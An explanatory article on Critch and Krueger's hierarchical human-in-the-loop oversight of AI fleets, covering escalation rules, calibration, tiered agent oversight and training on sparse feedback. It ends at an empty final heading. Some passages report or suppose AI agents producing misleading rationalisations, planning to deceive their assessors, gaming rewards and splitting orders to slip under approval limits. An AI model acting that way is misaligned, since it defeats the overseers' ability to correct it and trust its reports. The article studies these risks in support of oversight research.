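# Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning: Critch and Krueger's proposal for overseeing many AI systems

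## What Critch and Krueger proposed, and why

Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (HHL) is a proposal for supervising many AI systems at once. It arranges the systems in levels. A system that lacks the information or training to act safely sends a question to the level above, and people can answer at any level. Critch and Krueger proposed HHL in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), as the seventeenth of 29 research directions that might lower the chance of AI development causing human extinction. Andrew Critch then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger at Mila in Montreal.

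HHL addresses an oversight bottleneck, in which AI systems produce more decisions than the people responsible can review. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents that buy its supplies, and one person is responsible for everything they buy. If each agent makes 20 purchasing decisions a day, that person has 20,000 to review. At one minute per decision, they could review 480 in eight hours without a break, or 2.4 percent. The company could hire 41 more reviewers, but then somebody would have to step in when the 42 disagree, or when one of them meets a case too large to decide alone. Giving somebody that role is the start of a hierarchy.

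### One stakeholder, many systems

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and they classify it by whether there is one party or several on each side, with the human side named first. One shopper with one shopping agent is single/single delegation. The company with its 1,000 purchasing agents is single/multi. Several companies that share one purchasing system are multi/single, and a market where many companies send out many agents is multi/multi. HHL is a proposal for single/multi delegation.

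A "single" stakeholder, as Critch and Krueger use the term, can be an institution, provided its members are organised enough, and agree enough, that an AI system can treat them as one person. The label can therefore fit HHL even though the scheme has people at every level. A purchasing department with clerks, managers and a finance director counts as a single stakeholder if they all work from the same priorities, but no longer does if the finance director and the sales director send the agents contradictory orders and nobody can settle the matter. Critch and Krueger don't specify exactly when an institution qualifies. This matters more for HHL than for most of their directions, because each person added to the hierarchy might disagree with the others.

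Critch and Krueger also define "multiple systems" as units that run on physically or virtually separate computing resources, with a lot of information flowing within each unit and relatively little between them. A thousand copies of one model, each handling its own orders and exchanging only short messages, would count as a thousand systems under this definition.

It is tempting to think that the company could write one good set of instructions, give it to each agent, and be done. Critch and Krueger argue that instructing N systems does not break up into N separate problems, and the formalism they borrow makes the reason visible. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), each of N units sees only its own part of the world and picks its own action $a_i$. The world then moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and all the units share one reward:

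$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

Both expressions contain the whole list of actions, so whether agent 12 did well depends on what the other 999 did. If the warehouse needs 5,000 cartons and two agents each order 5,000, both have followed a sensible instruction and the company has 5,000 cartons too many. Critch and Krueger suggest that a separate coordinator could help, a unit whose only action in the world is to send messages to the others. They also choose not to treat the whole fleet as one agent, because that would hide the hard part, which is dividing up the work and deciding how much freedom each unit gets.

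### Questions up, answers down

The aim of HHL is to develop a hierarchy of AI subsystems that is "compatible with real-time human oversight at each level". An AI system, a person or both can occupy each position, or node, in the hierarchy. Passing a question to the next level up is called escalation. For example, a purchasing agent that finds an unfamiliar contract clause escalates the question to a supervising system, which escalates it again if it cannot answer. The answer comes back while the purchase is still open, so it can change what the agent does.

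The definition includes the phrase "compatible with", so a hierarchy with a role for a person at every level satisfies it even if most of those roles are unfilled. Critch and Krueger describe two arrangements that both count as HHL, one with people only at the topmost level and one with people at all or most levels. They prefer the second. They also set no time limit on "real-time".

The "learning" in the name refers to active learning, in which a system chooses which cases to ask a person about. Critch and Krueger think this may be necessary for any AI system to use human labour efficiently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the person must prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person must authorise serious actions. In machine learning, the person's responses become training data. A manager at an HHL node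 would do all three jobs with the same click.

### The tax board and the auditors

Critch and Krueger illustrate the idea with tax administration. California's Nonprofit Integrity Act requires charities with gross annual revenue of $2 million or more to have an independent certified public accountant audit their books every year. If the state's Franchise Tax Board tried to audit every company itself, it would have more paperwork than it could handle. Auditing firms serve as a layer between the board and the charities, and the number of firms can grow with the number of charities.

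The auditing comparison fits the 1,000 purchasing agents well in one respect. A society can add more auditing firms to check accounts in the taxpayer's interest without enlarging the tax board. Similarly, supervising nodes that each watch 20 agents can be added without enlarging the group at the top.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. An audit happens once a year, after the money has been spent, while HHL requires an answer before the agent signs. An auditor also chooses what to inspect, whereas in HHL the lower system has to detect that it needs help. Most of an auditor's value comes from being independent of the charity, but the nodes in a company's hierarchy belong to the same company and may well run on the same model. If they do, the supervisor could share the blind spot of the agent it supervises.

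Critch and Krueger call their analogies post hoc and say they apply only to the extent that AI systems work on principles similar to human ones. Elsewhere, ARCHES gives a reason to doubt that similarity. People understand other people partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and AI systems fail in ways that this method does not predict. An experienced auditor knows roughly what mistakes a tired bookkeeper makes, but nobody has a similar understanding of a new AI purchasing agent.

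### Reports and questions

Critch and Krueger's sixteenth direction, interpretable hierarchical reporting, is a companion to HHL. It also arranges AI systems in levels, like those of a business. Systems in "middle management" summarise what happens below them in reports that a person can read. A chief executive relies on managers in the same way, because she cannot follow thousands of employees but can follow a few managers and ask for detail where something looks wrong.

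Reporting and HHL differ in the purpose of their messages. "Packaging costs rose 8 percent because two suppliers closed" is a report that explains behaviour. "This supplier offers 12 percent off for a two-year contract; should the agent sign?" is a query, and the reply is an instruction. ARCHES therefore places reporting under comprehension (people understanding what the systems do) and HHL under instruction (people conveying what the systems should do). The two overlap slightly, since the middle managers in the reporting scheme also pass up a few questions.

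HHL still depends on reporting. The person deciding on the two-year contract relies on the account sent up with the question. Critch and Krueger worry that systems might learn to produce rationalisations, accounts that satisfy the reader without matching how the system reached its decision. If the account is misleading, the person will give a bad instruction even after considering it carefully.

HHL's other main requirement is calibrated confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that, for example, about 90 percent of the statements to which it gives 90 percent confidence turn out to be true. A calibrated agent can use its doubts to direct scarce human attention where it helps. Critch and Krueger point out that, to be useful, the choice of what to ask only has to beat choosing at random. In the purchasing case, suppose 200 of the day's 20,000 decisions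 are bad. A random sample of 480 would include about five of them. If the agents' doubts made a bad decision five times as likely to reach the reviewer, she would see 24.

The remaining 176 would include the cases where an agent was wrong but confident. ARCHES cites Su and colleagues (2017), who trained an image classifier to 86 percent accuracy, then found that changing one pixel could make it misclassify about 68 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 73 percent in the wrong label. Errors like these would give an agent no reason to ask for help. Critch and Krueger also suggest that calibration may be harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors.

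They name further dependencies, two of which bear directly on a fleet of agents. Oversight has to be strong enough to outweigh any tendency of a system to find loopholes in its overseer's judgement, so the designers would like a lower bound on the overseer's abilities and an upper bound on those of the system it oversees. A program that runs in many copies should also reason as though all the copies will make the same choice. For example, if a thousand agents stockpile cartons before an expected price rise, they might cause the rise, even though stockpiling would be prudent for a single agent.

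### Why people at every level

Critch and Krueger want people below the top level as well as at it, for reasons related to human extinction. If the aim were only to get questions answered, AI systems could fill all the lower levels.

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. Such a technology could be fatal even if nobody intended harm, because human bodies need a narrow range of air, temperature, water and food, and most large changes to the planet would leave that range. They then consider how a prepotent technology that people would not survive might come to be released. Its developers might not notice how powerful it was, or that its behaviour was incompatible with human life. It might get out without their permission,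 or somebody might release it on purpose. The danger might also arise from several groups' systems in combination, with no one team in charge.

Critch and Krueger worry that autonomous corporations could mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they no longer need anything people can offer, leaving people without the bargaining power to protect the conditions they live in. More human jobs in the hierarchy would slow that. The jobs could also help people keep the skills to manage dangerous technology, including AI, which they may lose if they hand all their thinking to machines. For this reason, Critch and Krueger require that the jobs exercise valuable skills, which clicking "approve" 480 times a day would not obviously do.

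The argument from jobs seems the weakest of the arguments for human nodes. One purchasing clerk's job has little bearing on whether humanity survives, and the argument works only if a large part of the economy keeps its clerks. But the competition that displaces people in the scenario would also tempt a company to remove the people from its human nodes. Critch and Krueger recognize this temptation and list it first among their four warnings about HHL.

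Critch and Krueger also make a less demanding argument, based on accountability. They observe that law and custom already cover how to hold people in a chain of command accountable. With a person at each node, those rules could affect the AI system through the answers that person gives. Company policies could guard against a single developer's oversights and leaks, while national or worldwide laws could address deliberate release and the case where nobody is in charge. The rules have force because people can suffer for breaking them, which Critch and Krueger call, "less euphemistically, the punishability" of the individuals in the system. They concede that it might feel "daunting" to be one of those individuals and to answer for global safety, but they think the tradeoff could well be worth it.

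A later paper, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), examines how well the European Union's AI Act fits AI agents. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, but the Act does not clearly require these companies to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and an agent that buys cartons would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

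Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem". One firm trains the model, another builds the agent, a third runs it and a fourth supplies its tools, so no one has the whole picture or full responsibility. Critch and Krueger's hierarchy sits inside one institution, where an employer can say who approved what, so this problem limits their claim without refuting it. A manager can answer for signing the two-year contract, but hardly for a flaw in a model that another company trained.

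### What became of the direction

The name did not catch on. Searches for "hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning" return ARCHES and summaries of it, but no later research that uses the term. These searches would miss any work that pursued the idea under another name.

In November 2020, Critch scored ten established research areas for their usefulness to existential safety. HHL is not among them, and none of the ten falls under single/multi. The list covered only areas that already had groups working on them, so the omission is better evidence about the state of the field than about any change in Critch's views. Accountability in machine learning scored 8 out of 10. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together by rewarding the outcomes of their actions, scored 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines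 that might endanger society. Critch also predicted that, unless humanity works hard to keep society simple and legible, events will move too fast for people to monitor and algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account. That would be a problem for HHL, which relies on people answering in real time.

Related work has continued under other names. Yan and Lipton, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also study hierarchy as a way to make human feedback go further, but they focus on a single model whose output is too long for a person to check, whereas HHL addresses the problem of having too many systems to oversee. On responsibility, which HHL also addresses, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) finds that multi-agent systems still lack mechanisms for enforcing accountability and monitoring, six years after Critch and Krueger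 proposed putting a person who could be punished at every node.

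## Placing people and deciding which questions go up

A company that builds such a hierarchy has to decide which nodes get a person and which questions a node must send to the level above instead of settling itself. Each decision constrains the other, because the share of questions that one level sends up determines the workload of the people above it.

### What a person at every node costs

Critch and Krueger claim that the amount of supervision in hierarchical reporting grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy. HHL has the same structure, and we can check the claim using the example of the 1,000 purchasing agents. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

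Suppose each supervisor oversees ten subordinates. The 1,000 agents need 100 first-level supervisors, who need ten second-level supervisors, who need one at the top, for a total of 111. The number of agents under a single top supervisor grows exponentially with depth, to 10,000 with a fourth level and 100,000 with a fifth. But the number of supervisors grows just as fast, to 1,111 and then 11,111, so there is about one supervisor for every nine agents at any depth. This may be cheap if the supervisors are AI systems, but if they are all people, the company has to hire in proportion to the number of agents.

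Depth can still protect the people near the top from too many questions. If each agent asks about every purchase, which in this example means 20 questions a day, each first-level supervisor receives 200. If supervisors pass up 10 percent, each second-level supervisor receives 20 questions from each of ten subordinates, which is 200 again, and so does the person at the top. At one minute per question, each of them spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day answering. If each level passes up 20 percent instead, the daily loads are 200, 400 and 800 questions, and the person at the top can't finish in a working day because answering 800 questions takes 13 hours and 20 minutes.

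In general, if each supervisor has $b$ subordinates and passes up a share $p$ of the questions, the load on a supervisor at level $k$ is

$$L_k = L_1 (bp)^{k-1}.$$

The load stays constant or falls at higher levels only if $bp \le 1$, so the share of questions passed up can be at most one divided by the number of subordinates per supervisor. Giving each supervisor more subordinates reduces the number of supervisors needed but lowers this limit. With 32 agents per first-level supervisor, 33 people could cover the fleet in two levels, but the first level could pass up only about 3 percent of the questions it received. Each first-level supervisor would also get 640 questions a day, nearly 11 hours of work, unless the agents asked less often.

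The table compares three ways of placing people in the three-level hierarchy when each level passes 10 percent of its questions up. AI systems fill the supervising nodes that people don't.

| Where the people are | People | Questions that reach a person | Human hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 1 | 200 (1%) | 3.3 |
| Top two levels | 11 | 2,000 (10%) | 36.7 |
| Every supervising node | 111 | 20,000 (100%) | 370 |

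Reviewing all 20,000 purchases without a hierarchy would take 333 hours. The fully staffed hierarchy takes longer because two or three people look at some of the questions, so it saves human time only if the agents ask less or AI systems answer some of the questions. The difference between 370 hours and 3.3 also makes it tempting to leave the human nodes empty.

### When a node should ask

The simplest rule is to ask when confidence is low, but how low depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the cut-off. Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of asking a person, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action, and $r$ the probability that the agent is right. Acting costs $(1-r)c_w$ on average and asking costs $c_\ell$, so the agent should ask when

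$$r < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a minute of the manager's time costs $1 and a wrong order costs $4, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. If a wrong order costs $50, the threshold rises to 98 percent.

This formula assumes that the person answers correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a junior AI model that can hand its task to a more capable senior model, and accounts for the chance that the senior is wrong. Once the junior has finished its work, the cut-off becomes the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the two costs. A senior that is right 90 percent of the time would lower the cut-off in the $4 example from 75 to 65 percent. Shaikh assumes that the senior's reliability does not depend on the evidence that made the junior doubtful. This assumption would often fail if the supervisors ran on the same model as the agents and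 shared their blind spots.

An agent can also be unsure about something that hardly matters, such as which of two equally good carton brands to buy. Instead of using a confidence cut-off, a supervisor can rank questions by the expected value of the answer. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar rule for statistical tests where people can check only some of an AI system's reports. The best policy is to have people check the reports where their answers would add the most information to what the AI system has already supplied. Purchasing isn't a statistical test, but ranking suits a hierarchy because it fixes the number of questions sent up, whereas a confidence cut-off lets the number vary. A supervisor with 200 questions can send up the 20 that matter most if the level above can answer only 20. If 40 deserve an answer that day, the company needs a rule for the other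 20. Delaying those purchases would be safer than letting the agents go ahead.

Rules based on cost also depend on whose costs they count. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies one to content moderation, where a model either decides on a post or sends it to a human reviewer. The paper prices a review at the reviewer's hourly rate and a missed error at the revenue lost when customers leave. That is reasonable for a platform managing its budget, but it gives no weight to harm to people who aren't customers. Critch and Krueger worry about this kind of harm, such as pollution or runaway resource use from many transactions that are each profitable. An agent following a cost rule would not ask about these harms unless somebody had put a price on them.

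### Calibration and confident errors

The confidence rule works only if the agent is well calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including hotel bookings, loan approvals and the labelling of toxic comments. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 20 points, a rule to act only when it is at least 75 percent confident will let it act when its real accuracy is 55 percent.

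An accurate average can hide large errors in particular conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78 percent, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition.

The models also differed in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini's escalation rate crossed 50 percent at an accuracy of about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's at about 91 percent. A company that swapped one for the other could see its supervisors' workload change sharply even if the purchases stayed the same. None of the eight models is close to today's strongest, so the figures are probably out of date. But neither size nor architecture predicted where a model's rate crossed 50 percent, which suggests that a company would have to measure this for each new model.

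Instructions helped some models more than others. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0 percent of the time, and telling it that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking raised this only to 63.9 percent. Also allowing it to reason at length raised it to 78.8 percent. After further training on worked examples of calculating whether to act or ask, it chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. However, it still relied on the prompts in these tests to tell it how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the trained model made up its own and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time.

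Better calibration would help, and Shaikh argues that it matters more than a cleverer rule for routing questions. But even a perfectly calibrated agent will be confident and wrong some of the time. If it is 95 percent sure of each of 1,000 purchases, about 50 of them are wrong. A rule that escalates only purchases below 90 percent confidence sends up none of the 50, so the manager knows roughly how many mistakes to expect but not which purchases they are.

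Rules based on severity can catch some of these, because they apply no matter how sure the agent is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for AI agents, asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. The four triggers it lists are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses websites, describes similar rules. Users confirm actions with real-world consequences and watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines some high-risk tasks altogether.

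A purchasing company could require approval for any contract longer than a year or any payment over $10,000. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) recommends enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a small trusted program that can block an action whatever the agent decides. A two-year contract would then go to a manager even if the agent was 99 percent sure it should sign.

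Fixed limits have their own gaps. An agent could split a $12,000 order in two to stay under the limit, and a thousand small orders could add up to a large mistake without any of them reaching it. Severity rules also use up supervisors' capacity. If 15 percent of purchases must go to the top, a hierarchy with ten subordinates per supervisor is over capacity before anyone asks a question because they are unsure.

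### A tiered system in medicine

The hierarchy in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these rules. It reviews medical cases using language models in roles such as nurse, pharmacist and specialist. One model chooses the expertise a case needs, and another assigns the roles to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning, and whether to escalate. The prompt tells agents to escalate if they are unsure, if the risk is high, or if the case is complex or needs other expertise. One agent's request is enough to escalate a case unless the tier above refuses it. Second-tier agents accepted 85 percent of requests, and third-tier agents 70 percent. A final model reads everything and makes the decision.

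Kim and colleagues compared the system with ten alternatives, including single models with various prompts, majority voting, and debate between models. When all of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiered system scored 62.0 percent on medical triage, compared with 57.1 percent for the best alternative. It gave appropriate answers to 64.6 percent of prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, compared with 60.6 percent for the best alternative. On two other tests its lead was about one point or less, which is within the variation between runs. The fifth test is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe lower scores as safer but then treat the highest score as the best.

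In one result, putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and better than using them only at the top. This makes sense if first-tier agents act as a filter, since agents in higher tiers never see a case that the first tier wrongly lets through. A person placed only at the top of an HHL hierarchy would miss such cases too.

The system also requested human review, and it tended to do so when agent confidence was higher. Scores above about 0.9 mostly came from cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, and an agent that is sure a patient is in danger has good reason to call a doctor. This makes the pattern less surprising, though Kim and colleagues call it counterintuitive. A rule that escalated only when the score was low would have blocked many of these requests.

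In a small trial, six doctors reviewed 20 triage cases. The system got eight right (40 percent) on its own and 12 (60 percent) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors working alone averaged 51.8 percent. The feedback spoiled none of the system's correct answers, but the whole gain comes from four cases. The doctors agreed moderately about how necessary human oversight was (a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). They hardly agreed on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how far to trust its handling of safety risks (−0.10). So passing a question up to a person may not settle it if another person at the same node would have answered differently.

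The trial provides little evidence about workload, because all the agents in a tier look at the same case, whereas a supervisor in the purchasing company handles questions from ten subordinates doing different work.

### Who answers for the whole

Accountability was one of Critch and Krueger's reasons for putting a person at each node. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how responsibility works in teams of AI agents. No people took part and nobody could punish the agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about accountable humans.

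In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two conflicting goals, which were to catch 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of the 28 septic patients in a test group of 100. At $4,000 per treatment, those 27 alone brought the average across the group to $1,080.

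The teams sacrificed more safety. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two least capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 points with Mythos Preview to 17 points with another model.

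Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap between single agents and teams.

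One remedy resembled HHL in that coders had to escalate any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because a coder who never runs the whole program has no concern to escalate. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification. For the recommender, the safety lead alone added only 1.5 points. Together, the lead and the specification added 8.5 points, less than the single agent's advantage of 12.4.

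Adding layers of management did not solve the problem. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, a team with a partner and four managers scored 0.95 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and a team without managers scored 0.81 points below. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's.

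People may behave differently because they can lose their jobs. That risk might make a manager check more carefully, or it might make them keep strictly to their own ten agents. The idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on people, including studies of bystanders who failed to help in an emergency when others were present. A company using HHL would therefore have reason to make one person responsible for the whole fleet, with authority to inspect and stop any part of it. Each morning, that person could check how many cartons the 1,000 agents had ordered in total, which no single agent would have a reason to do.

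## Training the systems on few human judgements

Unless the agents learn from a supervisor's answers, the same questions come back every day and the workload never falls. But reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, can take millions of steps, and people can judge only a tiny share of them. The reviewer who checks 480 purchases a day could give each of the 1,000 agents one judgement roughly every two days. If the agents are copies of one model, the company can pool those judgements to improve every copy at once, but most purchases still go unjudged.

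HHL therefore depends on methods for training each system to take many actions with sparse feedback. Critch and Krueger take this problem, and six approaches to it, from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper calls the problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems well when human judgement is too scarce or costly to apply to every decision.

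Amodei and colleagues frame it as semi-supervised RL. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its performance counts all of them. Over $N$ purchases with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the agent has to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

while observing $r_i$ only for the purchases in a small set $L$. An agent that makes 400 purchases a month might get ratings on ten, while the company pays for all 400. The agent could learn from the ten and ignore the rest, but this would generally be very slow. The aim is to get enough out of the other 390 to learn almost as fast as if the manager had rated everything.

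Much of this training depends on finding signs that are easy to check and that predict the more laborious human judgement. Amodei and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot whose real reward is a person's detailed inspection of the room. The robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it almost as well with even less effort. They argue that rare but reliable inspections would also discourage cheating, because visible dirt no longer predicts the real reward if the robot hides a mess under the rug. This requires the inspector to check under the rug at least some of the time.

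### Stretching a few judgements

The most direct approach is reward prediction. A model learns from the ten rated purchases to predict the ratings of the other 390, and the agent trains on these predictions, giving them less weight than real ratings. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) do something similar with language models in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*. A small classifier, trained on a few labelled examples, judges whether a model's reasoning is valid, and the model then trains on the reasoning that the classifier is confident about. In active reward learning, the agent also chooses which cases people label. A purchasing agent might request a rating for its first order from a new supplier but not for its fortieth order of cartons.

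Unrated purchases are useful even without a guessed rating, because they show what happened next. Many RL algorithms estimate the value of a situation $s$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation $s'$ that follows it:

$$V(s) = r + \gamma V(s').$$

An unrated purchase has no reward $r$, but the agent still observes the next state $s'$, which can make the estimate more accurate. The agent can also build a model of its surroundings from unrated purchases, including which suppliers deliver late, and use that model to plan.

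Distant supervision gives the agent information about many decisions at once, or rough hints about the right verdicts. For example, a manager might take a minute to say that no more than 5 percent of orders should need express delivery, which gives the agent a rough check on hundreds of purchases.

Recent work on language models shows that a few labels can help a great deal and that training without them can fail. When researchers train a model to solve mathematics problems, the label is usually the known correct answer. A substitute that needs no labels is the answer the model gives most often. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training on this substitute alone improved performance for a while and then made it collapse. When the most common answer was wrong, training rewarded the error and made it more common.

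Correcting a limited number of these errors helped most when Wang and colleagues chose the cases where the true answer would change the training signal the most. Training still collapsed with the other selection methods they compared, including random choice. Identifying the best cases exactly requires knowing the answers in advance, so they trained two small classifiers to approximate the choice. One estimated whether the common answer was right, and the other estimated how much a label would help. With labels for 20 percent of the problems, this method beat training without labels and closed much of the gap to training with labels for every problem.

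The savings can be larger. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, trained a model on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, and it outperformed the same model trained on 45,000 labelled ones. Their method used only the unlabelled problems on which the model's progress during training resembled its progress on the labelled ones. Without that filter, adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined a reward predictor with a method that actively chooses which pairs of responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the results of a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons.

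It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to a manager's opinions about suppliers. Asghari and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the human choices. The mathematics problems also have answer keys, unlike a purchase, which two managers may rate differently.

### Rewards from a manager

In hierarchical RL, a higher-level agent sets goals for lower-level agents and rewards them for reaching those goals. The top agent can learn from rare rewards because it makes few decisions, each covering a long period. The agents below it get frequent rewards, which require no human time because another agent gives them. This suggests that in HHL, a person could judge the top of the hierarchy occasionally while AI managers train everything underneath.

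Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) describes an early version. An agent had to find a goal in a maze. The researchers divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on, and gave each region a manager. A manager could order a move to the neighbouring region in one of four directions, or a search of the current region, and only the lowest level could take actual steps. If a manager ordered a move south and the agent ended up in the region to the south, the sub-manager got its reward, whether or not the goal was there. The lower levels could therefore learn to get around quite well before the agent first found the goal.

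Dayan and Hinton built the system on two rules. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-managers for carrying out its orders, even if the orders were mistaken, and gives them nothing for helping in some other way. Under "information hiding", each level has less to learn, because a sub-manager has no information about the task its manager received from above, and the higher manager has none about how the one below carried out its order.

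In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first than ordinary RL, because it wasted many moves learning which orders were possible, but it later became much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system was again slower at first, because it kept searching the old place, and faster later, because it already knew its way around. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage means little. They also point out that each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including useless ones, and that a manager's coarse view can omit details needed to solve the problem.

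Amodei and colleagues also note that subagents may act in ways that don't serve the top agent's real goals, just as the top agent may not serve the real goals of its builders. Reward hiding makes this easy. Suppose a purchasing manager wants to spend less on packaging overall and orders an agent to cut the price of cartons by 8 percent. The agent buys flimsy cartons and gets its reward, but the company pays more for broken goods. Information hiding makes the problem worse, because an agent that knows only about the price has no reason to ask its manager about breakages. A company that adopts the frequent rewards of feudal learning should therefore probably leave out the secrecy.

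*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes a similar failure in a more recent system. A search agent's job was to find documents for another model, but the first stage of training rewarded it for answering the question itself. This encouraged it to choose shallow, easily copied evidence over more informative documents. The second stage rewarded it when the other model answered correctly, which brought the agent's incentive closer to its purpose.

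Recent systems still use the basic division of rewards. In *S3* (2026), a worker earns reward for getting close to the manager's subgoal, while the manager's reward comes mainly from the environment. In *SCOPE* (2025), a "manager" proposes subgoals in text-based tasks and trains on final success, while an "employee" acts on the subgoals. The Chinese company Moonshot used RL to train an orchestrator, a model that creates and directs other agents, for its Kimi K2.5 system. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator directs up to 100 subagents, and Moonshot reports up to 300 for the next version.

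### Judging a book in pieces

The managers in feudal reinforcement learning were all machines. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test in which people judged the layers. OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The system cut a book into passages and summarised each one, then joined the summaries and summarised those, repeating this until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries at various levels and chose the better of two model outputs. They saw only the text that the model had to summarise at that step, so they could judge even the higher-level summaries without reading the book. Collecting the data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

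For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, often leaving out important details or missing the broader context.

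Part of the reason is that errors accumulated on the way up, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps. The training also rewarded each step separately and passed no rewards between levels. A summary of chapter 2 could get full marks while omitting a clue that mattered in chapter 30, and a person judging the next level up would not know the clue existed. A manager in a purchasing hierarchy has the same problem when rating a supervisor's decision based on the supervisor's own account.

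A more encouraging result for HHL is that training on only the opening passages of each book and the first summary above them worked about as well as training on all levels. Human judgements at the bottom of a hierarchy may therefore teach a model to do the upper steps too, at least if the steps are as alike as these were. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because Wu and colleagues found their models trained on all levels disappointing. They also used one model on one divisible task, whereas HHL has many systems whose actions affect each other.

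### A replaceable overseer

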